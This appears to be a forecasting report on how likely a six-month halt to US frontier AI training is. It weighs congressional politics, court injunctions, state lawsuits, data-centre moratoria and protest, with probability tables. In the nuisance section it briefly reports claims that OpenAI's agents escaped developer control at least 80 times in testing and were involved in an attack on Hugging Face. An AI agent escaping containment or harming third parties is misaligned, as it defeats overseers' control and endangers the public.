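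Trump would almost certainly veto a standalone bill imposing a pause. On 22 September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Congress could attach the pause to a bill he wanted, such as the annual defence bill. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But Republicans defied him then to save a bill they already supported. If he vetoed the bill because of the pause, they could remove the pause and pass the rest.

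While Trump is president, the veto is a bigger obstacle to a pause than the filibuster, so Democrats would gain little by abolishing the filibuster to pass one. The filibuster could become the bigger obstacle from January 2029. If the new president supported a pause, the bill would need only 60 votes in the Senate, or a majority willing to change the rules.

### The calendar

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed lapses, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. The next Congress lasts two years, and the election to choose Trump's successor is on 7 November 2028, about eight weeks before it ends. The new president takes office on 20 January 2029. A halt must begin by about 1 July 2029 to last six months before 2030, so the new president and Congress would have just over five months to put one into force.

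Congress can pass a law within five months, but it seldom does so on an issue this contentious. Each of the laws below created a new federal agency, targeted a particular technology company or regulated frontier AI.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | In force | Months from bill to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Act | June 2002 | November 2002 | January 2003 | 7 |
| Dodd–Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | December 2009 | July 2010 | July 2011, when the bureau opened | 20 |
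| Federal law to ban TikTok or force its sale | March 2024 | April 2024 | January 2025 | 10 |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's frontier AI law | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

The median is 12 months. The Sanders–Casar pause would take less time because its sponsors want it to start immediately, before the department exists, so the relevant period is from introduction to signature. The median for that period in these five cases is about seven and a half months. The two laws that took five months or less were responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to fears of Chinese control over an app, and in both cases the president wanted the law.

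All five also succeeded, which most bills do not. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows how slowly even narrow AI bills move. The No FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies, has sponsors in both parties. It was introduced in 2025 and had not advanced by August 2026. A bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue had passed the Senate but not the House.

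Even if Congress passed a pause over Trump's veto, he might not enforce it. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, two days before it took effect, but Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending the reprieve for a year. AI executives would have more reason to comply than TikTok did, since they could go to prison and a later president could prosecute them. Still, Apple and Google put TikTok back in their app stores within a month, once the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not be penalised.

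### What voters want

Members of Congress might vote for a pause if they thought their seats depended on it. In an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The result shows that voters care about AI, but it doesn't show what they want done about it. Some may have been thinking of electricity bills. In an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in September, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about the environmental effects of AI, up from 41% a year earlier.

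Two polls in spring 2023 found majority support for a pause, but the size of the majority depended on how the question was worded. In April, YouGov asked roughly 20,800 American adults whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, using several descriptions of the open letter that had proposed it. Depending on the description, 58% to 61% said yes and 19% to 23% said no. Rethink Priorities, a research group, put a more neutrally worded question to about 2,400 adults and estimated that 51% of the public supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

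Vaguer questions get more agreement. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. Asked whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up, 72% chose slowing down and 8% chose speeding up. "Slow down" can mean anything from a safety test to a ban, so the 72% includes many people who might reject a compulsory halt.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults about superintelligence in autumn 2025. In total, 64% thought either that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable or that it should never be developed. Only 5% wanted development to continue quickly and without regulation.

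All of these polls predate the accidents of summer 2026, which have probably raised support. But none included questions about prison sentences, a new department or falling behind China, and opponents of an actual bill would focus almost entirely on those issues. The polls suggest that a member of Congress could vote for a pause without angering most voters, but they don't show that voters would punish a member who preferred audits.

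### What the states can do

States have moved faster than Congress. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois lawmakers took up a bill in 2025 that would require safety protocols and outside audits. These are all transparency rules, and a company that broke them could be fined but could continue training.

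California came closer to a stronger rule in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their large models and let the attorney general sue to prevent harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He has since become more supportive of oversight, and in September 2026 he signed an order to speed up a state law that provides for independent oversight of AI companies.

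The midterms made stronger state laws more likely. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. But a state that banned frontier training within its borders would mostly send it elsewhere, because developers have large data centres in several states and can rent others. To force a halt, the state would have to bar companies based there from training anywhere, or bar companies that train anywhere from selling in the state. A company would argue that the state was regulating business in the rest of the country, which the Constitution restricts. The Supreme Court was fairly tolerant of such laws in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions in other states. But that law regulated a product that Californians buy, whereas a training ban could apply to a new model while the developer sold Californians only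 an older one.

Congress could also override a state pause. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so they seem reluctant to give the industry blanket protection. The rewritten FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are weaker than its own rules, so it would leave a state pause in effect. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't override a state law by itself, so a judge would have to strike down the pause.

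### A rough probability

The chance that Congress enacts a pause depends mainly on who is president. Until 20 January 2029, a pause would require a disaster bad enough to change Trump's mind or turn a quarter of Republican senators against him. A central guess for that period is 0.5%. The estimates after that date assume an even chance that the new president would sign a pause if Congress passed one. Congress would still probably start with something milder, so the chance that it passes a pause by 1 July 2029 is perhaps 1%. With another year to work, the chance might be 3%.

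| When the halt begins | President would sign, or Congress would override | Congress passes a pause in that time | It lasts six months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 January 2029 | 0.5% for both steps together | – | 85% | 0.4% |
| 20 January to 1 July 2029 | 50% | 1% | 85% | 0.4% |
| 1 July 2029 to 1 July 2030 | 50% | 3% | 85% | 1.3% |

The chance that an act of Congress causes a national halt is therefore about 0.9% by the end of 2029, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 3%, and about 2% by the end of 2030. If the risk under Trump is spread evenly from January 2027, the chance is about 0.1% by the end of 2027 and 0.3% by the end of 2028. State laws might add 0.1 percentage points a year, but only to the chance of a halt at a single company. Like the figures for presidential orders, these overlap with any separate estimate for accidents.

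## Could a court order training to stop?

A court can act faster than Congress because a judge can stop a company's conduct while a lawsuit is still under way. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge for such an order against OpenAI, which would bar the company from developing new AI models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. No other motion on public record asks a judge to stop a developer's frontier training immediately.

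### What a plaintiff has to show

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, suffered or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. An author whose book a company copied easily meets this test, but someone who fears that AI will end civilisation probably does not. State courts can apply looser rules, and an attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without a personal injury.

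Uthmeier is asking for what most courts call a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until the judge decides the case. Federal judges apply the four-part test that the vessel owners met in the drilling case (likely success, irreparable harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest). Harm is irreparable only if money cannot make up for it later, and Perez notes that the Supreme Court has rejected requiring only a "possibility" of such harm as "too lenient". That makes the test hard to meet for a catastrophe that has not happened. A developer would also argue that a halt would cost it billions and help China.

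Governments can often get an injunction more easily than private plaintiffs. Florida Attorney General Uthmeier, for example, argues that the state does not need to prove irreparable harm (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Private plaintiffs normally also have to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. For a $1 billion training run, the bond could be more than any nonprofit can afford, although judges sometimes set a token amount in public-interest cases.

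### How long an order would last

A federal judge can issue an emergency order without hearing the defendant, but it expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction lasts until the judge lifts it or decides the case. Deciding a case can take years, so an injunction still in force after its first few weeks could easily last six months.

The defendant can appeal at once and ask for a stay, which suspends the injunction during the appeal. A stay kept Napster, the music-sharing service, running for months. In July 2000 a judge ordered it to stop users from trading copyrighted songs, and an appeal court stayed the order two days later, hours before it was due to take effect. The appeal court upheld most of the ruling in February 2001. The injunction led Napster to shut down that July, and the service never reopened in its original form.

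Several of the AI cases are in California, where an appeal automatically suspends an order that compels a company to do something, but not one that forbids it to do something. A developer would presumably argue that an order to shut down a run already in progress compels it to act, so an appeal would suspend the order.

### The most advanced cases

| Claim | Case | What the plaintiffs want | Position in late 2026 | Could it stop all frontier training? |
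|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Music publishers v. Anthropic | No training on their lyrics | Judge refused an injunction in March 2025; fair use undecided | No |
| Unlawful data | Federal Trade Commission v. Rite Aid | Deletion of facial-recognition models and a ban on using the technology | Ordered in 2024, with Rite Aid's agreement | No |
| Consumer protection | Florida v. OpenAI | No new models without outside approval | No ruling by mid-November | Yes, until approval |
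| Public nuisance | California v. OpenAI | Money and an end to the practices at issue | Filed on 16 November | Probably not |
| Liability for a shooting | Victims' families and survivors v. OpenAI | To hold OpenAI liable | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the claims | No |

### Copyright

US copyright law lets a judge forbid further infringement and, in a final judgment, order the destruction of infringing copies. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times asked for the destruction of every GPT model and training set that contained its work. Lawyers disagree about whether a model counts as a copy of the texts it learned from.

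The question of a court order will not arise if training is "fair use", an exception in copyright law that permits some copying without permission. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan will soon consider whether it is, in lawsuits by the Times, the Authors Guild and others that were sent to his court together in April 2025. He has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups but has not yet ruled on fair use, nearly three years after the Times sued.

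The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) shows that other judges have disagreed. In June 2025 two California judges, William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, ruled for Anthropic and Meta respectively, though Chhabria warned that copying for AI training will often be illegal. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeal court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 of a rival's summaries of points of law. The judges noted that ROSS's tool, unlike a chatbot, cannot write new text, so the ruling may not apply to frontier models.

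A developer that loses will probably pay rather than stop. Alsup allowed Anthropic to train on books but not to keep a library of pirated copies, and Anthropic settled the claim over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) describes the settlement as apparently the largest copyright settlement by an AI company. The settlement may make injunctions harder to win, because a developer can now point to an amount that authors accepted as compensation.

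Judges have twice refused to restrain an AI developer before trial. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee declined to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics. She said the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market while fair use was still unsettled, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics*. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the Indian news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI, according to AZB & Partners' *Delhi HC’s Interim Order On ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. OpenAI* (2026).

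### If Lee had said yes

If Lee had barred Anthropic from training on the lyrics of 500 songs, each about 300 words long, the company would have had to leave out about 150,000 words. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. In a collection of that size, the lyrics would be about one word in 70 million, and a model trained without them would hardly be worse.

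Suppose the order arrives 60 days into a 120-day pretraining run that includes the lyrics. The company stops the run, spends 21 days removing the lyrics and convincing the judge that they are gone, and starts again from the beginning. The model arrives 81 days late, because the company loses 60 days of work and another 21 days to the pause. But training has stopped for only those 21 days, far short of six months. The company could shorten the pause by buying a licence or starting a different run that never used the lyrics.

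An order covering all copyrighted text would be much harder to meet. The developer would need thousands of licences, or would have to train on older books, public records and text written by other models. Even then, it could continue reinforcement learning on an existing model unless the judge also barred work on that model. If the judge ordered the developer to destroy the model but did not restrict training, the developer would have a strong reason to train a replacement.

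### Consumer protection and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. It also plans to question their top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, as of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

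The FTC can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or about to do so. The judge weighs the FTC's chance of winning against the competing interests, and courts have traditionally not required the FTC to prove irreparable harm. To stop training as an "unfair" practice, the FTC would have to show that training causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits of training do not outweigh. The break-in at Hugging Face might help to establish the injury. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force and is unlikely to seek a halt that the president opposes.

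Perez describes two cases in which the commission ordered a company to delete AI models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete models built from users' facial data without proper consent. It also ordered Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to delete its facial-recognition models and barred it from using the technology in its shops for five years. That ban was longer than six months, but it covered only one use of AI by a retailer. Neither order would have stopped a developer from training a new model on data it could lawfully use.

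### The state attorneys general

Florida's case goes further because Uthmeier wants to restrict development itself. He argues that the defendants "have publicly endorsed" an injunction because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for a slower pace of frontier development, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. A federal judge had already sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so an appeal would go first to a state appeals court.

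The judge could easily grant much of the motion without restricting training. Uthmeier also wants to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from describing the product as safe. Both requests fit his claim that the company misled consumers, but a worldwide limit on development fits it poorly. Three days before the motion, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, which gives the judge less reason to hurry. If the judge did require outside approval, the company could offer the auditor it has promised to hire under the White House accord, and might have approval within weeks.

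Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026), seven of their attorneys general are Republicans, so Trump's opposition to AI regulation has not kept Republicans from suing. The states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A ban that depends on proof of safety could last well over six months, as the 737 MAX grounding did. But this one would cover all of OpenAI's frontier training only if a judge defined "self-improving" very broadly. The main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, though Iowa brings a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

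### Nuisance and negligence

An accident gives plaintiffs a better case for interfering with training, because it can show that developing a model is dangerous before its release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). Bonta argues that this created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or comfort. He seeks money and an end to the practices that allegedly broke the state's unfair competition law (Sostav, *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*). OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

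If Bonta wins, the obvious order would require better containment and monitoring, and OpenAI could comply and keep training. Nuisance cases can also take many years. California's counties and cities fought paint manufacturers over lead in old houses from 2000 until 2019, when three companies agreed to pay $305 million.

Negligence suits are less likely to halt training because they usually seek compensation for past harm. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that in November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss claims over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A large award might make a developer more careful, but it would not prohibit training.

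### Why a national halt is much less likely

An injunction binds the defendant and those acting in concert with it, so OpenAI's competitors could keep training if Uthmeier won. Judges also tend to separate cases against companies whose conduct differs. When a group of writers sued six AI companies together for copyright infringement, a federal judge made the writers bring separate lawsuits, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. An appeals court's ruling against one developer could influence cases against the rest, but each could still defend itself, settle or change its data.

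One pending lawsuit could in principle halt the whole American industry. On 12 November Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. These are all the signatories of the White House accord except Nvidia. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, both of which restrict suits by private plaintiffs. To sue under the unfair competition law, they must have lost money or property, though the state's highest court ruled in 2023 that a group can count staff time it diverted to fighting the practice it is suing over. They would then have to persuade a state judge to stop the five companies from developing these models anywhere, over risks that Congress and the president have declined to regulate.

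### No injunctions so far

Frontier developers have faced at least 45 lawsuits. Governments filed 11 of them (Florida, British Columbia, the eight states and California), and clients of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed 16. Another 16 are copyright cases, including the dozen combined in Manhattan. The other two are the nonprofits' suit and a proposed class action over children's data. The true total is probably much higher, since Newsroom America counts dozens of private suits against OpenAI alone.

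No injunction is known to have stopped a frontier training run, but this is weak evidence because most of the lawsuits are unfinished and few of the plaintiffs have asked a judge to stop training. If every lawsuit had the same independent chance of producing such an injunction, zero in 45 would rule out a chance above 6.4% per lawsuit, with 95% confidence, and zero in 100 would rule out a chance above 3%. However, judges have ruled on only two known requests to restrain a developer before trial, and two refusals are consistent with a success rate as high as 78%. An estimate therefore has to rely more on how poorly the available legal claims suit an order to halt training.

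Suppose judges rule once a year on a request to stop all of a leading developer's frontier training, grant 2% of these requests, and 15% of the resulting halts last at least six months. The last figure is low because a halt could end early through a stay, a settlement or the company meeting the judge's conditions. The chance of a six-month halt at one company would then be 0.3% a year, with a plausible range of 0.05% to 1.5%. That adds up to about 0.2% by the end of 2027, 0.5% by the end of 2028, 0.8% by the end of 2029 and 1.1% by the end of 2030. For a national halt, even 0.01% a year seems high. A serious accident would raise all of these figures, because judges would no longer have to guess whether the harm was likely.

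## Could protest stop training?

Protesters have been demanding a pause in frontier training since 2023, but there is no public record of them delaying a training run. In principle, they could force a halt by blocking the work (physically or by cutting off a developer's income), persuading the people who build the models to stop, or pushing officials to pass a law or issue an order. By December 2026, only pressure on officials had led to binding restrictions on the AI industry, and those restrictions apply to new data centres, not to training.

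### Blocking the work

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a San Francisco-area group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI development, chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat down in front of it. Police cited them and cut the chain, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). One of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. She argued that the blockade had been necessary, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for her, but the jury rejected that defence, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from the building, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect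 with Rafael Mandelman*.

Closing a developer's offices would not interrupt training, because the chips are in data centres elsewhere and staff can control them from home. To stop a run for six months, protesters would have to occupy, or cut power to, every large data centre the developer uses. Keeping repair crews out would probably not be enough. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, a cluster without repairs would lose less than 5% of its chips in six months at that rate, though a cooling or network failure could do more damage. A blockade would also need the government's tolerance, because police would not otherwise leave protesters in control of a multibillion-dollar site for half a year.

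To stop training, a boycott would have to leave a developer unable to pay for it. No protest so far is known to have cost a developer noticeable revenue.

Most protesters stay within the law. The leaders of PauseAI, a campaign founded in 2023, called their methods "very moderate" in 2024 and said they were not considering sit-ins, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). The protests have grown fast, but from a tiny base. About 20 people came to PauseAI's London protest in May 2024. In February 2026, PauseAI marched through London with a new campaign, Pull the Plug. About 300 people took part at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes hundreds marching there again after the summer's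 accidents, some of them calling for an immediate moratorium on training larger systems.

A march in San Francisco on 11 July 2026 drew about 400 people according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), or just over 200 according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Its leader, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, and a member of Stop AI did the same outside Anthropic that autumn. Trazzi's group wants the head of every major laboratory to promise to pause frontier development if all the others credibly do so. The companies have not answered the group directly, although Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said "I think so" when a journalist asked him in January about a collective pause. Such a pause would be voluntary. Only the group's larger aim,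 an international agreement to stop training more capable models, could lead to a forced halt.

### Could the staff stop it?

Researchers have much more leverage than marchers. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers paid that much could easily afford six months without a salary.

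On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 a day later. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

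The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early count relayed by the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. The share among senior researchers was higher. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

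In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and workers at several companies then urged their executives to pause, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A former OpenAI employee announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety promises. Staff have won some smaller arguments. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and its president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. But on 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

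There is no public record of a strike or walkout by the people who train frontier models. The closest event was a vote by Google DeepMind's British staff in May 2026 to form a union, the first at a frontier developer. One worker cited reports of a coming deal with the Pentagon, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. More than 100 Google AI employees had already asked for limits on military use of the company's models, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, but Google made the deal anyway. In September, 14,000 security guards authorised a strike at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The guards work for outside contractors and have no part in training.

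A strike would stop training for six months only if most of the people who can manage a large run refused to work and the company failed to replace them. Even if every signer at Anthropic walked out, nine-tenths of the staff would remain, although losing so many senior researchers would hurt the company more than losing a typical tenth of its staff. The signers' leverage is likely to shrink, because Anthropic's models already write most of the code the company adds to its own systems, as Nolan notes. US labour law protects strikes over pay and working conditions, but it may not protect one over what a company chooses to build, so the company might be able to dismiss the strikers. They could also lose unvested shares around the time of a stock-market listing.

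A staff strike should count as an outside force if management tries to continue training and organised workers prevent it, because the developer has not chosen to stop. If executives agree with their staff and pause, the pause is voluntary. A pause conceded to avoid a strike falls under the same rule as one conceded to an official's private threat. Amodei and two rival chief scientists signed the July statement, so staff pressure seems far more likely to produce a voluntary pause than a strike.

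### Stopping the buildings

Opponents of data centres have achieved much more than opponents of training. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed what her office described as a one-year moratorium on new data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the order suspends only certain state environmental permits. Projects that have complete applications or need only local approval may be able to go ahead. The pause ends when the state finishes an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline. New York had not attracted the largest data centres in any case, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026).

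Fourteen state legislatures had considered restrictions on data centers by July, but counties and towns had imposed most of those in force, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine came close to a statewide freeze in April, but its governor vetoed it to protect a project in a town that had lost its mill.

Texas matters more because it has the most data-centre capacity in the country, counting sites under construction. In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, suspended approvals for new grid connections during an audit of proposed projects, according to UA.News' *Winners of US gubernatorial elections promise to limit data centers* (2026). In September he ordered a halt to new environmental permits, though the state agency reportedly kept issuing some. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat him in November, has promised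 a moratorium and takes office on 19 January 2027.

Other states may follow. Georgia's governor-elect has promised a temporary suspension, and Ohio's governor-elect supports a conditional one. In New Mexico, where developers are building a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, governor-elect Deb Haaland plans to pause new large projects on her first day in office (KRWG, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026). Arizona's Democrats intend to take up a moratorium in January (Boan, *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*, 2026). Maryland's governor has proposed new rules but not a pause (Willis and Wintrode, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*, 2026). Bernie Sanders's earlier bill would stop construction nationwide.

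Investors took the threat seriously. Two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq fell more than 5% by midday, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026), a politically slanted source. The article also relays a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, with about 25% in Texas alone.

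Even if those states froze every planned project, the other 55% could go ahead. Withholding building permits also wouldn't stop training at finished data centres that already have chips and power. A large campus can take about two years to build, so an 18-month freeze from January 2027 would mostly reduce the computing available from 2028 onwards. Developers could also build elsewhere. Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes the head of a climate-risk company who expects data centres to move to states with friendlier rules. It also reports a think-tank president's warning that companies could build them overseas. Despite the local bans, companies had 7,481 megawatts of data centre capacity under construction in the eight largest North American markets in the first half of 2026, nearly 25% more than a year earlier.

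To force a halt, a state would have to disconnect data centres that are already running. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency, but grid emergencies last hours or days.

Most of these politicians don't want to stop AI. They are responding to complaints about electricity bills, water and noise, which developers can pay to resolve. Ohio's governor-elect would let new data centres open if their owners covered all utility costs, hired union labour and met environmental standards. "It is not that I hate data centers," Hinojosa said. "I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas." Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed New Mexico's moratorium, worries that her new allies will use the moratorium to weaken the rules that follow.

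Still, opinion changed quickly. Colleagues told Lara Cadena in July that her proposal was "dead on arrival", and by September Haaland had added a moratorium to her platform. Campaigners against training could benefit from a similar shift, especially if voters came to see a training pause as another way to stop the data centres they dislike.

### Movements that stopped a technology

The nuclear and crop cases below are widely documented, but the year of the first protest in each is approximate because smaller protests usually came earlier.

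| Target | First large protest | Legal effect | Years between | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned reactor at Wyhl, West Germany | 1975 | A court suspended construction in 1975 | Less than 1 | Occupation of an unbuilt site |
| All German reactors | 1975 | Phase-out law in 2002, emergency shutdowns in 2011 | 27 and 36 | Greens in government, then Fukushima |
| Genetically modified crops in the European Union | 1996 | No new approvals from 1998 to 2004 | About 2 | Mad cow disease, and an approval system that governments could block |
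| Seabrook nuclear plant, New Hampshire | 1977 | No permanent stop; one reactor opened in 1990 | – | – |
| Frontier AI training | 2023 | None by December 2026 | – | – |

At the site of the planned Wyhl reactor, police removed the first occupiers after two days, but about 28,000 people then retook the site. A court suspended construction the following month. A higher court reversed the decision, but the utility never built the reactor. Protesters tried similar tactics at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested 1,414 people in 1977, but the owners still finished one of the two planned reactors. A blockade can evidently stop construction if courts or politicians give way.

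Germany took decades to shut reactors that were already running. The Greens, a party that grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, joined the government in 1998, and the phase-out law followed in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed course after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Within four days it announced a three-month shutdown of the oldest reactors, and parliament made their closure permanent that summer. Courts later ruled the emergency order against one plant unlawful, but the new law had already closed it permanently. Protesters had spent 36 years building support for a shutdown before the accident made a rapid one possible.

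European campaigners against genetically modified crops won much faster. They began protesting in earnest when American modified soya reached European ports in late 1996. Months earlier, the British government had linked mad cow disease to human deaths, which badly damaged trust in food regulators. Supermarkets dropped modified ingredients, and the European Union stopped approving new crops in 1998. Governments that opposed the crops only had to refuse approval. Farmers in Spain went on growing modified maize that the EU had already approved, much as AI developers would go on using their existing clusters if governments refused to approve new ones.

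Data centres, like those crops, are vulnerable to protest because they need permits that officials can withhold. But American developers need no permit to train, so officials who sympathise with the protesters can't stop training by refusing one. A licensing law would give them that power, and is probably the most useful thing protesters could win short of a pause.

A legal stop to AI training would already have come by about 2025 if it followed the timetable of the European crop freeze, but would not come until 2050 if it followed that of Germany's phase-out law. These cases are too different to predict a date, but neither gives much reason to expect protest alone to stop training before 2030.

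### What protest adds to the forecast

Some activists already see legislators as their main target. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI had begun demonstrating outside City Hall because officials are "the ones that need to stop those companies". But even sympathetic officials often ask for voluntary action. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to work together to pace development.

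The probability that protest by itself halts training for six months is therefore very small. If a strike or blockade has a 1% chance each year of stopping all of a leading developer's frontier training, and 5% of those stops last six months against management's wishes, the chance of such a halt is 0.05% a year, with a plausible range of 0.01% to 0.3%. At 0.05% a year, the cumulative chance is about 0.03% by the end of 2027, 0.08% by the end of 2028, 0.13% by the end of 2029 and 0.18% by the end of 2030. The chance that protesters directly cause a national halt is close to zero.

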